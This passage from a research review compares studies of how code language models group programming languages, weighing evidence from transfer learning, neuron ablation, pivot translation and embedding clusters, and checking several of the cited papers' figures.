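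|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising programs that do the same thing | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.49 |
| Repairing broken programs | 0.98 | 0.75 | 0.28 |
| Detecting errors that stop a program from compiling or loading | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.49 |
| Naming the type of algorithm | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.01 |

As with StarCoderBase, training on almost any language was much better than no training.

The researchers then clustered the languages by their transfer scores. For program repair, the clusters paired C with C++, JavaScript with TypeScript, Lisp with Scheme, and Python with its extension Cython. Relatedness mattered less in the other tasks. Baltaji and colleagues suggest this is because repair requires a deeper understanding of the language. A simpler reason may be that repair was the only one of these four tasks in which the model had to write code.

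Even in repair, the best source language was sometimes unrelated to the target. For Bash and Clojure it was Brainfuck, a minimal language with eight one-character commands. Training on Brainfuck may have taught the model to copy most of the broken program and change very little, since it can't have taught the model any Bash keywords. Copying probably scores well here because the researchers measured overlap with the correct program rather than running the result.

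Three of the target languages with little training data, Swift, Dart and Visual Basic, also appear in the six clusters. Their best sources were:

| Target | Best source for recognising equivalent programs | Best source for repair |
|---|---|---|
| Swift | JavaScript | Kotlin |
| Dart | Scala | D |
| Visual Basic | Scala | JavaScript |

None of these sources belongs to its target's cluster, although the study tested at least one source from each cluster. A randomly chosen source would be in the target's cluster only about one time in six, so the result doesn't support the clusters, but it isn't strong evidence against them. Baltaji and colleagues also tested each pair of languages only once, so a source that won narrowly might not win if the test were repeated.

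Family trees also did poorly at predicting the best source languages. One of the methods tested chose the languages with the shortest path to the target in a diagram of programming history. In every task, it did worse than the two models trained on many features of the languages, though the error bars overlapped. On average, the most useful features were shared keywords and shared names.

The researchers added a fifth task, in which a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, wrote functions after seeing three examples in another language. The best predictors for this task were whether both languages use explicit types and how many literals, such as numbers and strings, their programs shared.

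### Choosing a source language for Ruby

In *On the Transferability of Pre-trained Language Models for Low-Resource Programming Languages* (2022), Chen, Fard and colleagues chose training languages for Ruby by their similarity to it. The similarity score averages two measures, each scaled to a maximum of 1: the cosine similarity between embeddings of code in the two languages, and the number of closely matching passages a clone detector finds. PHP scored 0.92, Python 0.55, JavaScript 0.52, Go 0.46 and Java 0.14.

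The study was meant to keep every language with a similarity score of at least 0.5, but it kept Go and dropped JavaScript when, by the published scores, it should have done the reverse. In seven of eight models, fine-tuning on Ruby, PHP, Python and Go still gave better descriptions of Ruby code, measured by BLEU-4, than fine-tuning on all six languages. The BLEU-4 scores remained very low, with the largest improvement from 2.4 to 3.4 out of 100. The study did not test other sets of four languages, so it is unclear whether similarity made the difference.

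In a separate experiment, the researchers took models that had never trained on Ruby, fine-tuned them on one other language at a time and tested them on Ruby. Fine-tuning on Python gave the best results for all five models, both in describing code and in finding it. PHP had a much higher similarity score than Python and more training examples, about 524,000 against 412,000, so the score failed to identify the best source language and the amount of data doesn't explain Python's advantage. The result fits better with Diera and colleagues, who found Python and Ruby close together, than with the six clusters, which separate them.

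### Which languages help each other in pre-training

Fine-tuning starts with a model that already knows several languages. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Code*, trained models from scratch on pairs of languages instead. For each of seven languages, they trained one model on the same 64 billion tokens twice, and others on those tokens plus 64 billion from a second language. They then measured how much the second language lowered the loss on new code in the first, compared with repetition:

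| Language | Best partner | Second-best partner |
|---|---|---|
| Java | C#, 20.6% | JavaScript, 12.6% |
| JavaScript | Python, 5.5% | TypeScript, 4.7% |
| Go | Python, 4.8% | TypeScript, 4.4% |
| Rust | JavaScript, 4.2% | TypeScript, 4.1% |
| TypeScript | Python, 4.2% | JavaScript, 3.3% |
| C# | Python, 3.8% | TypeScript, 3.7% |
| Python | Java, 1.4% | none of the others helped |

C# gained only 1.9% from Java, less than it gained from Python, TypeScript, JavaScript or Rust, even though Java and C# are the study's main example of related languages helping each other. Cosine similarity is the same in both directions, so a similarity matrix cannot by itself predict that one language in a pair will gain more than the other.

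Java's percentages also look inflated. Its loss after repetition was 0.903, the highest of the seven languages, although the same study ranks Java among the most predictable. A weak baseline would make every partner look helpful but wouldn't change their order, so C# is still Java's best partner by a wide margin.

TypeScript and JavaScript are the most similar pair of languages in the study, but both did better when paired with Python than with each other. The training data may explain this, because Yang and colleagues describe the Python code in their training collection as parallel to the code in the other languages. If they used that collection here, the training data for each pair with Python included many of the same programs in both languages, which might have helped regardless of Python's syntax.

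### The order of training languages

Yun and colleagues also tested whether a model learns better when similar languages come first. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on ten languages in sequence, with 1,260 samples per language, and used CodeBLEU to measure how closely the model's code resembled a reference solution. Because Llama 2 is mainly an English model, they ordered the languages by similarity to English, starting with AppleScript and Python and ending with C++ and Haskell.

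| Order | Average CodeBLEU |
|---|---|
| Closest to English first | 28.03 |
| Three random orders | 27.07, 27.25, 26.90 |
| Furthest from English first | 26.49 |

The reported improvement implies that the original model scored about 15.3. The best order therefore gained about 12.7 points, and the random orders gained 11.7 on average, so almost all the benefit came from fine-tuning and about one point depended on the order. That point is larger than the differences between the random orders, so the effect may be real, but the paper reports only one score for each order.

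This experiment provides little evidence about language families because it uses only similarity to English. Reversing the order leaves the same languages next to each other, with Java beside C++ both times, so placing related languages together can't explain the difference between the best and worst orders.

Forgetting might explain the difference, because a model trained on one language after another tends to perform best on the latest ones. Starting with the languages closest to English leaves Java, C++ and Haskell until last, and these may be the ones Llama 2 most needs more training on. To test whether the families matter, researchers could compare an order that keeps each family together with one that alternates between families, ending both with the same languages.

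### Translating through a third language

Go's central position in the similarity matrix suggests it could serve as a pivot, an intermediate step between two other languages. Yun and colleagues had Qwen2.5-Coder-14B translate 164 Python programs into six languages, either directly or through one of the other five. They counted a translation as correct if it passed all its tests.

Go had the highest average gain, 4.02 percentage points, compared with 3.41 for Java. But these averages cover different targets, since a language can't be the pivot for translations into itself. Go's average includes translation into Java, which had the most room for improvement, while Java's average includes translation into Go, where it gained almost nothing. A fairer comparison, calculated here from the published scores, uses only the four targets they share:

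| Target | Correct when translated directly | Change through Go | Change through Java |
|---|---|---|---|
| C++ | 87.80% | +0.61 | 0.00 |
| JavaScript | 87.80% | +1.83 | +4.27 |
| PHP | 85.98% | +3.65 | +4.26 |
| Ruby | 89.02% | +3.66 | +7.93 |
| **Average of these four** | | **+2.44** | **+4.12** |
| Java | 80.49% | +10.36 | – |
| Go | 87.80% | – | +0.61 |

On the shared targets, using Java as the pivot produced 27 more correct translations out of 656, and using Go produced 16 more, with each program worth 0.61 points. This difference of 11 is too small to show that Java is the better pivot in general, but it removes the evidence that Go is. Of the 33 correct translations gained by using Go across all five targets, 17 were into Java.

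Whether the pivot is statically typed predicts the results better than its centrality. The three statically typed pivots, C++, Go and Java, raised the average by 3.4 to 4.0 points. The three dynamically typed pivots, JavaScript, PHP and Ruby, changed it by −1.3 to +0.3 points. JavaScript had the worst average, even though it is similar to many of the target languages. Yun and colleagues found that most failures through JavaScript were type mismatches, and they suggest that the language conveys too little information about types. With a statically typed pivot, the model has to work out the types in the Python program before the second translation. This fits what Baltaji and colleagues found, that explicit types help predict which examples are useful to Llama 3.3.

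The pivot translations also had an advantage over the direct ones, because the researchers used each intermediate program for the second step only after it passed a test. They don't explain what happened to the programs that failed. Direct translation into Java succeeded for only 132 of the 164 programs, yet translation through Java produced 159 correct Ruby programs. This could hardly happen if the model had only one attempt at each Java program and failures were final. The model probably had further attempts at the intermediate programs, and the direct translations may not have had the same chance. All six pivots went through this check, so it doesn't easily explain why only three of them helped.

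Go may also be useful as an intermediate language because models translate well from it. *Unraveling the Potential of Large Language Models in Code Translation* (2024), an earlier paper that Gu and Shen also worked on, tested CodeLlama 13B on many pairs of languages and found that Go was the easiest to translate from and Python the hardest. Translating through Go would then make the second step easier, whether or not Go is at the centre of a language map.

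Training can also turn one language into a pivot for translating between others. Yang and colleagues trained models on Python programs paired with their translations in six other languages, with no direct pairs between those six. The models also became better at translating between the six, for instance from Java to Go. The researchers suggest that the models learned to use Python as an implicit intermediate. They chose Python as the link when they built the data, so a model's best pivot may depend on which languages its training data pairs together.

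### Training a language's own neurons

Yin and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on one language at a time, training only the parts of the model associated with their selected neurons. Performance on the other languages fell by 2.6% on average, compared with 7.0% after training with LoRA, a common method that freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices.

The 4.4% difference is probably only about one problem per language. All the scores are even percentages, which suggests 50 problems per language, and 4.4% of the original model's average score of 45% is about two percentage points. Training the selected neurons did better than LoRA on Python (46% against 42%) and C++ (50% against 48%), but worse on JavaScript (44% against 52%).

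It is also unclear which weights the researchers trained. The paper describes unfreezing whole modules that contain selected neurons, but one of its example modules would hold about 0.7% of the model's weights, which is more than the share reported for any language. Those shares range from 0.03% for Go to 0.48% for Python and are almost exactly proportional to the number of neurons selected for each language, so the researchers may have trained only the weights of the selected neurons. LoRA trained 0.53% of the weights in every case, so part of its greater forgetting could come from changing more of the model. Training equal numbers of random neurons would have controlled for this.

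If the advantage holds up, it supports localization, meaning that some neurons matter more to one language than to others, but it doesn't show that languages form groups. Testing for groups would mean checking whether training the C++ neurons improves Java more than it improves Go or Python. The published side effects show no clear pattern of this kind. Training the Go neurons improved Python from 36% to 42%, while training the Python neurons lowered Go from 48% to 38%. Go's score fell whenever the model trained on another language, with either method, even though Go is supposed to be similar to many languages.

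Yin and colleagues trained LoRA matrices in the middle layers, which they call concept layers, and in the layers above them, first on Python and Java descriptions and then on Ruby. This gave a BLEU-4 score of 16.15 on Ruby. The same two-stage training over a broader set of layers scored 14.66, slightly below the 14.80 from training those layers on Ruby alone. Whether other languages help therefore seems to depend on which layers are trained. But they always used Python and Java together, so the experiment can't show which helps more with Ruby.

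### Answers in the wrong language

A model's mistakes could also reveal which languages it confuses. *Programming Language Confusion* (Moumoula, Nikiema and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on six multilingual datasets and found that writing in a language other than the requested one was a widespread problem. Some of the models specialised for code did this most often.

Such mistakes can come from a model's strong default preferences, so they don't always mean that two languages are similar inside the model. When models could choose the language in *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (2025), they used Python for at least 93.5% of the tasks on all but one benchmark. A model that writes Python when asked for Ruby may just be using its default language.

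Differences in how well models write each language have also become small, at least on standard problems in common languages. *PerfArena* (2026) checked recent models' solutions to programming problems in up to seven languages. In 89.2% of 1,287 combinations of model and problem, the solutions passed in every language tried, and in 10.3% they passed in some languages but not others. The mixed results may not reflect weak knowledge of a language, because a correct program can exceed the time limit in a slower language and the models had only one attempt per language.

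Wrong-language answers could still provide evidence of grouping if researchers corrected for each model's defaults. Suppose a model answers in Python for 8% of Ruby requests and for 8% of requests for every other language. Its Ruby mistakes are then no evidence that it groups Ruby with Python. If the same model answers in C# for 3% of Java requests but almost never for other languages, that lower rate is better evidence that it treats Java and C# as similar.

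## Where the groupings agree and where they conflict

No two of these studies used the same models, languages and measure, so their groupings are hard to compare directly. The table lists their main results. It also includes *McEval* (2024), a coding benchmark in many programming languages, which embedded its snippets with CodeBERT and then clustered the languages.

| Study | Models | Languages | Measure | Closest | Most distant | Central language |
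|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Katzy and colleagues | CodeBERT, one copy per language | 20, with Go but not C# | similarity of the same token | C++, Python, Go, Java, JavaScript | R, Mathematica | none named |
| *McEval* | CodeBERT | those in the benchmark | similarity of snippets | C, C++, Java; scripting languages | none named | none named |
| Kargaran and colleagues | CodeLlama 7B, Llama 3.1 8B | 7, with C# but not Go | matching of translations (MEXA) | C#, C, C++, Java; PHP and Python each with JavaScript | Python | C# |
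| Yun and colleagues | ada-002, UniXcoder, BGE | 19, with Go but not C# | similarity of language vectors | C, C++, Java, Swift; Python, Visual Basic, AppleScript; four other clusters | Haskell, Fortran | Go |
| Yin and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 5, with Go but not C# | damage from removing neurons | C++ and Java; Python and JavaScript in Llama only | not measured | not measured |
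| Yang and colleagues | new models trained on pairs of languages | 7, with Go and C# | drop in loss from adding a second language | Java and C# | Python, which gained least | Python, best partner for JavaScript, Go and C# |
| Diera and colleagues | StarEncoder, CodeLlama 7B, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 11, with Go and C# | similarity of language vectors after subtracting the average | Python and Ruby; C and C++ in two models | varies by model | none |

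### C, C++ and Java

The grouping of C, C++ and Java has the broadest support. Yun and colleagues found them in one cluster, *McEval* lists them as close, and all three were near the top of the MEXA ranking by Kargaran and colleagues. These studies used different code, so the grouping can't be due to one unusual dataset.

The ablation evidence covers only part of the group because Yin and colleagues didn't test C. In both models, removing the C++ neurons harmed performance on Java more than removing random neurons did. The difference was about 10 percentage points in Llama and 18 in Qwen, where the same neurons were also important for every other language.

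Diera and colleagues found C and C++ close in StarEncoder and Qwen but less so in CodeLlama. All three models processed the same programs, so the programs can't explain this difference. Yet CodeLlama is one of the two models in which C and C++ scored well on MEXA. The two results are compatible because an offset between two languages has little effect on MEXA scores.

The evidence that these languages are close is stronger than the evidence that they form a separate family. A family's members should be closer to one another than to outsiders, and the studies disagree about which languages are outsiders. Katzy and colleagues found C++ and Java about as close to Python, Go and JavaScript as to each other. In CodeLlama, Diera and colleagues found Go in one group with Java and C, and Python, Ruby, Kotlin and JavaScript in another. Yun and colleagues grouped Go with JavaScript outside the C family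 and placed Swift inside it.

C# probably belongs with C, C++ and Java. It ranked first on MEXA, and Java gained far more from training alongside C# than alongside any other language. Yun and colleagues did not include C# in the nineteen languages they clustered, though they call it a member of the C family in their introduction.

### Python's neighbours

Python has a different closest relative in almost every study. Yun and colleagues grouped it with Visual Basic and AppleScript, while Kargaran and colleagues found that its best match was JavaScript. Removing Python neurons severely impaired JavaScript performance in Llama 3.1 but not in Qwen. Diera and colleagues found Python close to Ruby in all three of their models.

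Yun and colleagues nevertheless describe the findings of Kargaran's group as "consistent with our hierarchical clustering results". This claim matters because there is no accepted set of correct language families to compare the clusters with. Yun and colleagues instead validate the clusters by their agreement with human classifications and earlier neuron studies, and by their usefulness for training.

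The paper summarises the earlier findings as two groups, one with C, C++, C# and Java and the other with Python, PHP and JavaScript. It claims that its own clusters are consistent with these findings. They do keep C, C++ and Java together, and PHP with JavaScript, but Python is in another cluster and C# is not included.

The disagreement about Python and JavaScript might disappear if both studies compared the same languages. The MEXA test covered seven languages, which didn't include Visual Basic or AppleScript, so JavaScript could be Python's best match there even if Visual Basic is closer. Without those two languages, Python would be alone in its cluster, and the studies would agree if its vector were closer to JavaScript's than to those of C, C++, Java and PHP. The similarity matrix behind the tree contains these comparisons, but Yun and colleagues don't discuss them.

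The studies conflict more clearly on Ruby, which was available in both. Yun and colleagues put it in a cluster with Raku, apart from Python. A tree can separate two fairly similar languages if each has an even closer partner, so the clustering may exaggerate the disagreement. The studies also used different code. Diera and colleagues used programs that people had submitted to competitions, while the six clusters are based on snippets that GPT-4o wrote. At least one of its Ruby snippets uses Java-style variable names.

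The evidence for a link between Python and JavaScript is strongest in Meta's models. The link appears in the MEXA scores for CodeLlama and Llama 3.1, in the ablation test on Llama 3.1, and in the language vectors from CodeLlama. Each of these measures used a different set of programs. In the Qwen models, the ablation test found no such link, and the language vectors were less sharply divided into groups. The link may therefore exist in the Llama family but not in code models generally.

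Yin and colleagues suggest that architecture or training data explains the difference between Llama and Qwen, but they tested neither. Their Qwen model is also four times the size of their Llama model.

### Go or C# at the centre

Go was the most central language in one study and C# was in another. These results don't directly conflict, because the first study didn't include C# and the second didn't include Go. Java came second in both rankings, at least for Llama 3.1. It could well rank first in both if Go and C# were left out, but the margins are too small to support a firm conclusion.

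Adding C# to the nineteen languages might not displace Go. Java's mean similarity to the eighteen others was 0.38 and Go's was 0.39. For Java to catch up, C# would have to be about 18 × 0.01 = 0.18 more similar to Java than to Go. That would be an unusually large difference, since scores among the five mainstream languages ranged from 0.37 to 0.56. But the means are rounded, so the true gap between them could be anywhere from almost 0 to almost 0.02, and a much smaller difference could be enough. C# could also have a higher mean than either.

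Yun and colleagues cite an earlier paper as further support for Go. Gu and Shen worked on both papers, so the earlier one isn't independent confirmation.

Diera and colleagues included both languages and found no centre. They also ranked the languages by how well each served as the intermediate in their searches, which started from either a program or an English problem description. A lower average rank is better:

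| Intermediate language | Code to code | English to code |
|---|---|---|
| PHP | 4.36 | 4.84 |
| C++ | 4.39 | 4.63 |
| JavaScript | 4.43 | 4.31 |
| Ruby | 4.55 | 2.43 |
| Java | 4.61 | 6.77 |
| Go | 4.81 | 6.83 |
| C | 5.01 | 6.51 |
| Kotlin | 5.02 | 6.08 |
| C# | 5.08 | 7.10 |
| Python | 5.90 | 3.23 |
| Rust | 6.97 | 8.09 |

Each code-to-code search had nine possible intermediates, so a language of average usefulness would have a rank of 5. Nine of the eleven languages, including Go and C#, are within 0.7 of that, and the other two, Python and Rust, are clearly worse. PHP also lost its lead to Ruby when the researchers compressed the embeddings more heavily, and to Java in a version of Qwen trained to follow instructions.

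These results suggest that Go's and C#'s narrow leads aren't a general feature of code models, but they don't rule out a central language in the embedding models that Yun and colleagues used. Python's low rank is more consistent with earlier work, since Python was also last on MEXA.

### The six clusters against braces and typing

Counting pairs of languages shows how closely the six clusters match human classifications. The nineteen languages form 171 pairs, and in 27 of these both languages are in the same cluster. If the clusters followed type checking, most of those 27 pairs would contain two statically typed languages or two dynamically typed ones. If they followed surface syntax, most would contain two languages that mark blocks with braces or two that don't.

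The following count is based on the published clusters. Scala and Raku count as brace languages, and Raku also counts as dynamically typed. Visual Basic allows both static and dynamic type checking, so it is counted both ways.

| Cluster | Pairs | Agree on braces | Agree on typing, Visual Basic static | Agree on typing, Visual Basic dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C, C++, Java, Swift | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
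| Rust, JavaScript, Dart, Go, Kotlin, PHP | 15 | 15 | 7 | 7 |
| Visual Basic, Python, AppleScript | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Ruby, Raku | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Fortran, Pascal | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Haskell, Scala | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **All pairs inside clusters** | **27** | **25 (93%)** | **17 (63%)** | **19 (70%)** |
| All pairs of languages | 171 | 87 (51%) | 93 (54%) | 87 (51%) |

The clusters match brace use much better than they match static or dynamic typing. Assigning the nineteen languages at random to clusters of the same sizes would produce at least 25 agreements on braces only about once in 1,000 tries. Random assignment would match the typing result about once in 5 tries if Visual Basic counts as static, and about once in 20 if it counts as dynamic.

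The figure for braces makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because braces were chosen as the test after the clusters were known. Languages differ in dozens of ways, and trying enough of them would eventually turn up a good match by chance. A fair test would require choosing the feature in advance and checking it against clusters from new languages or snippets.

The advantage of braces over typing also comes entirely from one cluster. JavaScript and PHP are dynamically typed but share a cluster with four statically typed languages, so typing conflicts with the tree on eight pairs. Among the twelve pairs in the other clusters, braces match the tree on ten and typing matches it on ten or twelve. If JavaScript and PHP had formed their own cluster, typing would have matched the tree about as well as braces.

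Scala's classification makes little difference. Scala 3 also allows blocks marked by indentation, and counting it as an indentation language would raise the agreement to 26 of 27.

Braces don't explain the six clusters, since the twelve languages that use them are spread over four. In particular, braces can't separate the C family from the cluster with JavaScript and Go. A better rule for separating these two is whether a function definition begins with a type, as in C, C++, Java and Dart, or with a keyword such as `func` or `fn`. It puts eight of the ten languages in the right cluster but swaps Swift and Dart. This rule, too, was chosen after the clusters were known.

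### Different sets of languages

The studies conflict, possibly because they compared different languages, measured different quantities, picked up similarities in the text of the code, or used models with different amounts of training data.

The choice of languages in each study largely explains the conflict between Go and C#, and probably explains part of the disagreement about Python. A language's closest relative can only be another language in the same study, and each study compared Python with a different set of languages. The MEXA test left out Ruby, Visual Basic and AppleScript, and the study by Diera and colleagues left out Visual Basic and AppleScript.

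The results look more alike if we consider only C++, Java, JavaScript and Python, which all appear in the five studies by Katzy et al., Kargaran et al., Yun et al., Yin et al. and Diera et al. C++ and Java are usually grouped together. JavaScript is sometimes grouped with Python and sometimes separate from both Python and the C family. No study clearly groups Python with C++ or Java while leaving JavaScript out.

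This explanation doesn't account for why Diera and colleagues found Python close to Ruby while Yun and colleagues separated them, since both studies included both languages. It also doesn't account for why Yin and colleagues got different results for JavaScript from two models, since they tested the same five languages in each. Repeating the clustering with only the languages that other studies used would take little effort and show how much the tree depends on the selection.

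### Different quantities

The studies use words such as "close" and "aligned" for different quantities. Similarity between language vectors mostly reflects the language part that Utpala and colleagues separated from the rest of an embedding, while MEXA mostly tests whether the meaning part is preserved in translation. Ablation measures whether a model needs the same neurons to write two languages.

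The best evidence for this explanation of why studies disagree is that Diera and colleagues found different "central" languages within a single study, using the same models and competition problems throughout. Python ranked tenth of eleven as an intermediate between programming languages but second as an intermediate from English. Ruby and Python were the best intermediates from English, but searching directly from an English description worked best when the solutions were in PHP, C++ or C#.

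Two studies using CodeBERT also disagree about Lisp. *McEval* describes Common Lisp and similar functional languages as close to one another, but Katzy and colleagues found Lisp and Emacs Lisp no closer to each other than to other languages. *McEval* used embeddings of snippets, and Lisp snippets are full of nested parentheses. Katzy and colleagues used 2,718 tokens that occur in all twenty languages, so parentheses had little direct weight. This difference in what they measured seems a likely cause of the disagreement, although the models also differed because Katzy and colleagues trained a separate copy for each language.

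The measures also differ in whether they have a direction. Java and C#, for example, gained unequally from each other. Two studies that disagree about whether two languages are "close" may both be right about the same model because they measure closeness differently.

### Surface text

Textual similarity explains the agreements better than the conflicts. C, C++ and Java look alike, so almost any measure that responds to text will group them together. Python looks least like the other six languages in the MEXA test and ranked last. The brace count suggests that textual similarity also explains the six clusters. Language-specific neurons for human languages depend heavily on the script, so it would not be surprising if those for programming languages depended similarly on symbols and keywords.

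Wilam's scores for neurons shared between Python and Rust provide a more detailed test. The two languages share keywords for loops, branches, returns and loop control, such as `for`, `if`, `return` and `break`. They use different keywords for functions (`def` and `fn`) and imports (`import` and `use`), and usually for defining types. In Qwen, all four constructs with shared keywords scored higher than the other three. Function definitions, which also differ in using an indented block in Python and braces in Rust, scored lowest.

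DeepSeek-Coder showed nearly the same pattern, except that type definitions scored higher than loop control. Wilam's method excludes neurons that respond to the keyword alone, so the pattern isn't just a reaction to the word. Still, seven constructs is a small sample, and constructs with the same keyword may also be more alike in meaning.

Other results don't fit an explanation based only on text. In Qwen, nine keywords from Rust's system of types and traits (named sets of operations that a type can support) shared many neurons. Their average overlap was 0.535, compared with 0.112 for random groups of keywords. Wilam notes that nothing in the surface syntax marks these keywords as a group. This evidence covers one language, but it shows that the model can group code by function as well as by appearance.

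Program length is another surface property that affects the results. Before Diera and colleagues corrected for it, the correlation between length difference and similarity ranged from 0.24 to 0.49 in absolute value. Their Python solutions averaged 279 characters and their C# solutions 1,438, so length could make Python look more distant from C# than it is, at least in studies that don't control for it.

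When two models group the same programs differently, as CodeLlama and Qwen do with C and C++, the difference must come from how they use the text rather than from the text itself.

Researchers could measure the effect of braces using Scala 3, which lets the same program use either braces or indentation. They could write each program both ways, keeping the names and logic identical. If the indented version moved closer to Python and Haskell, and the version with braces moved closer to Java, at least part of the grouping would come from how the code looks.

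### Amount of training data

Too little data can make a language look more isolated than it is, as the inconsistent COBOL and WebAssembly vectors suggest. Training can also move a language closer to the others, as Go's shift after pre-training showed. It is much less clear that more data puts a language at the centre.

A lack of data can't explain why Mathematica was among the most distant languages. It had about 1.04 billion tokens, more than any other language in the collection that Katzy and colleagues used, while the five languages closest to one another had between 183 million and 368 million each. However, all the models trained for the same number of steps, so extra data mostly meant less repetition. Python is a similar case in larger models, since it is very common in training data but came last on MEXA.

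Yang and colleagues provide a better control because they gave each language the same number of training tokens. Java still gained most from C#, so the link doesn't depend on either language being more common.

They also trained separate models on each language with equal budgets and estimated the loss that would remain however large the model or dataset became. C# had the lowest estimate, followed by Java and Rust at about the same level, then Go, TypeScript, JavaScript and Python. The MEXA test included four of these languages, and they ranked in the same order for both Llama models: C#, Java, JavaScript and Python.

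Two unrelated rankings of four languages have a 1 in 24 chance of matching exactly. Languages with stricter, more regular code may be easier both to predict and to match with their translations. This could explain C#'s lead and Python's low score without depending on the amount of data, but the evidence is limited.

The kind of training data could matter more than the amount. Data that often includes the same program in two languages could lead a model to align them, even if neither language is common. Differences in how often such pairs appear might explain why Llama links Python with JavaScript and Qwen doesn't, but nobody has compared the two models' training data in enough detail to tell.

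Yang and colleagues have already trained models that could be used to test whether Go or C# is central when all the languages have equal data, and whether changing the proportions moves the centre. One model has 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on 50 billion tokens in each of seven languages, including Go and C#. Another of the same size was trained on the same total amount of code in different proportions. The test would measure MEXA and the similarity of language vectors in both models.
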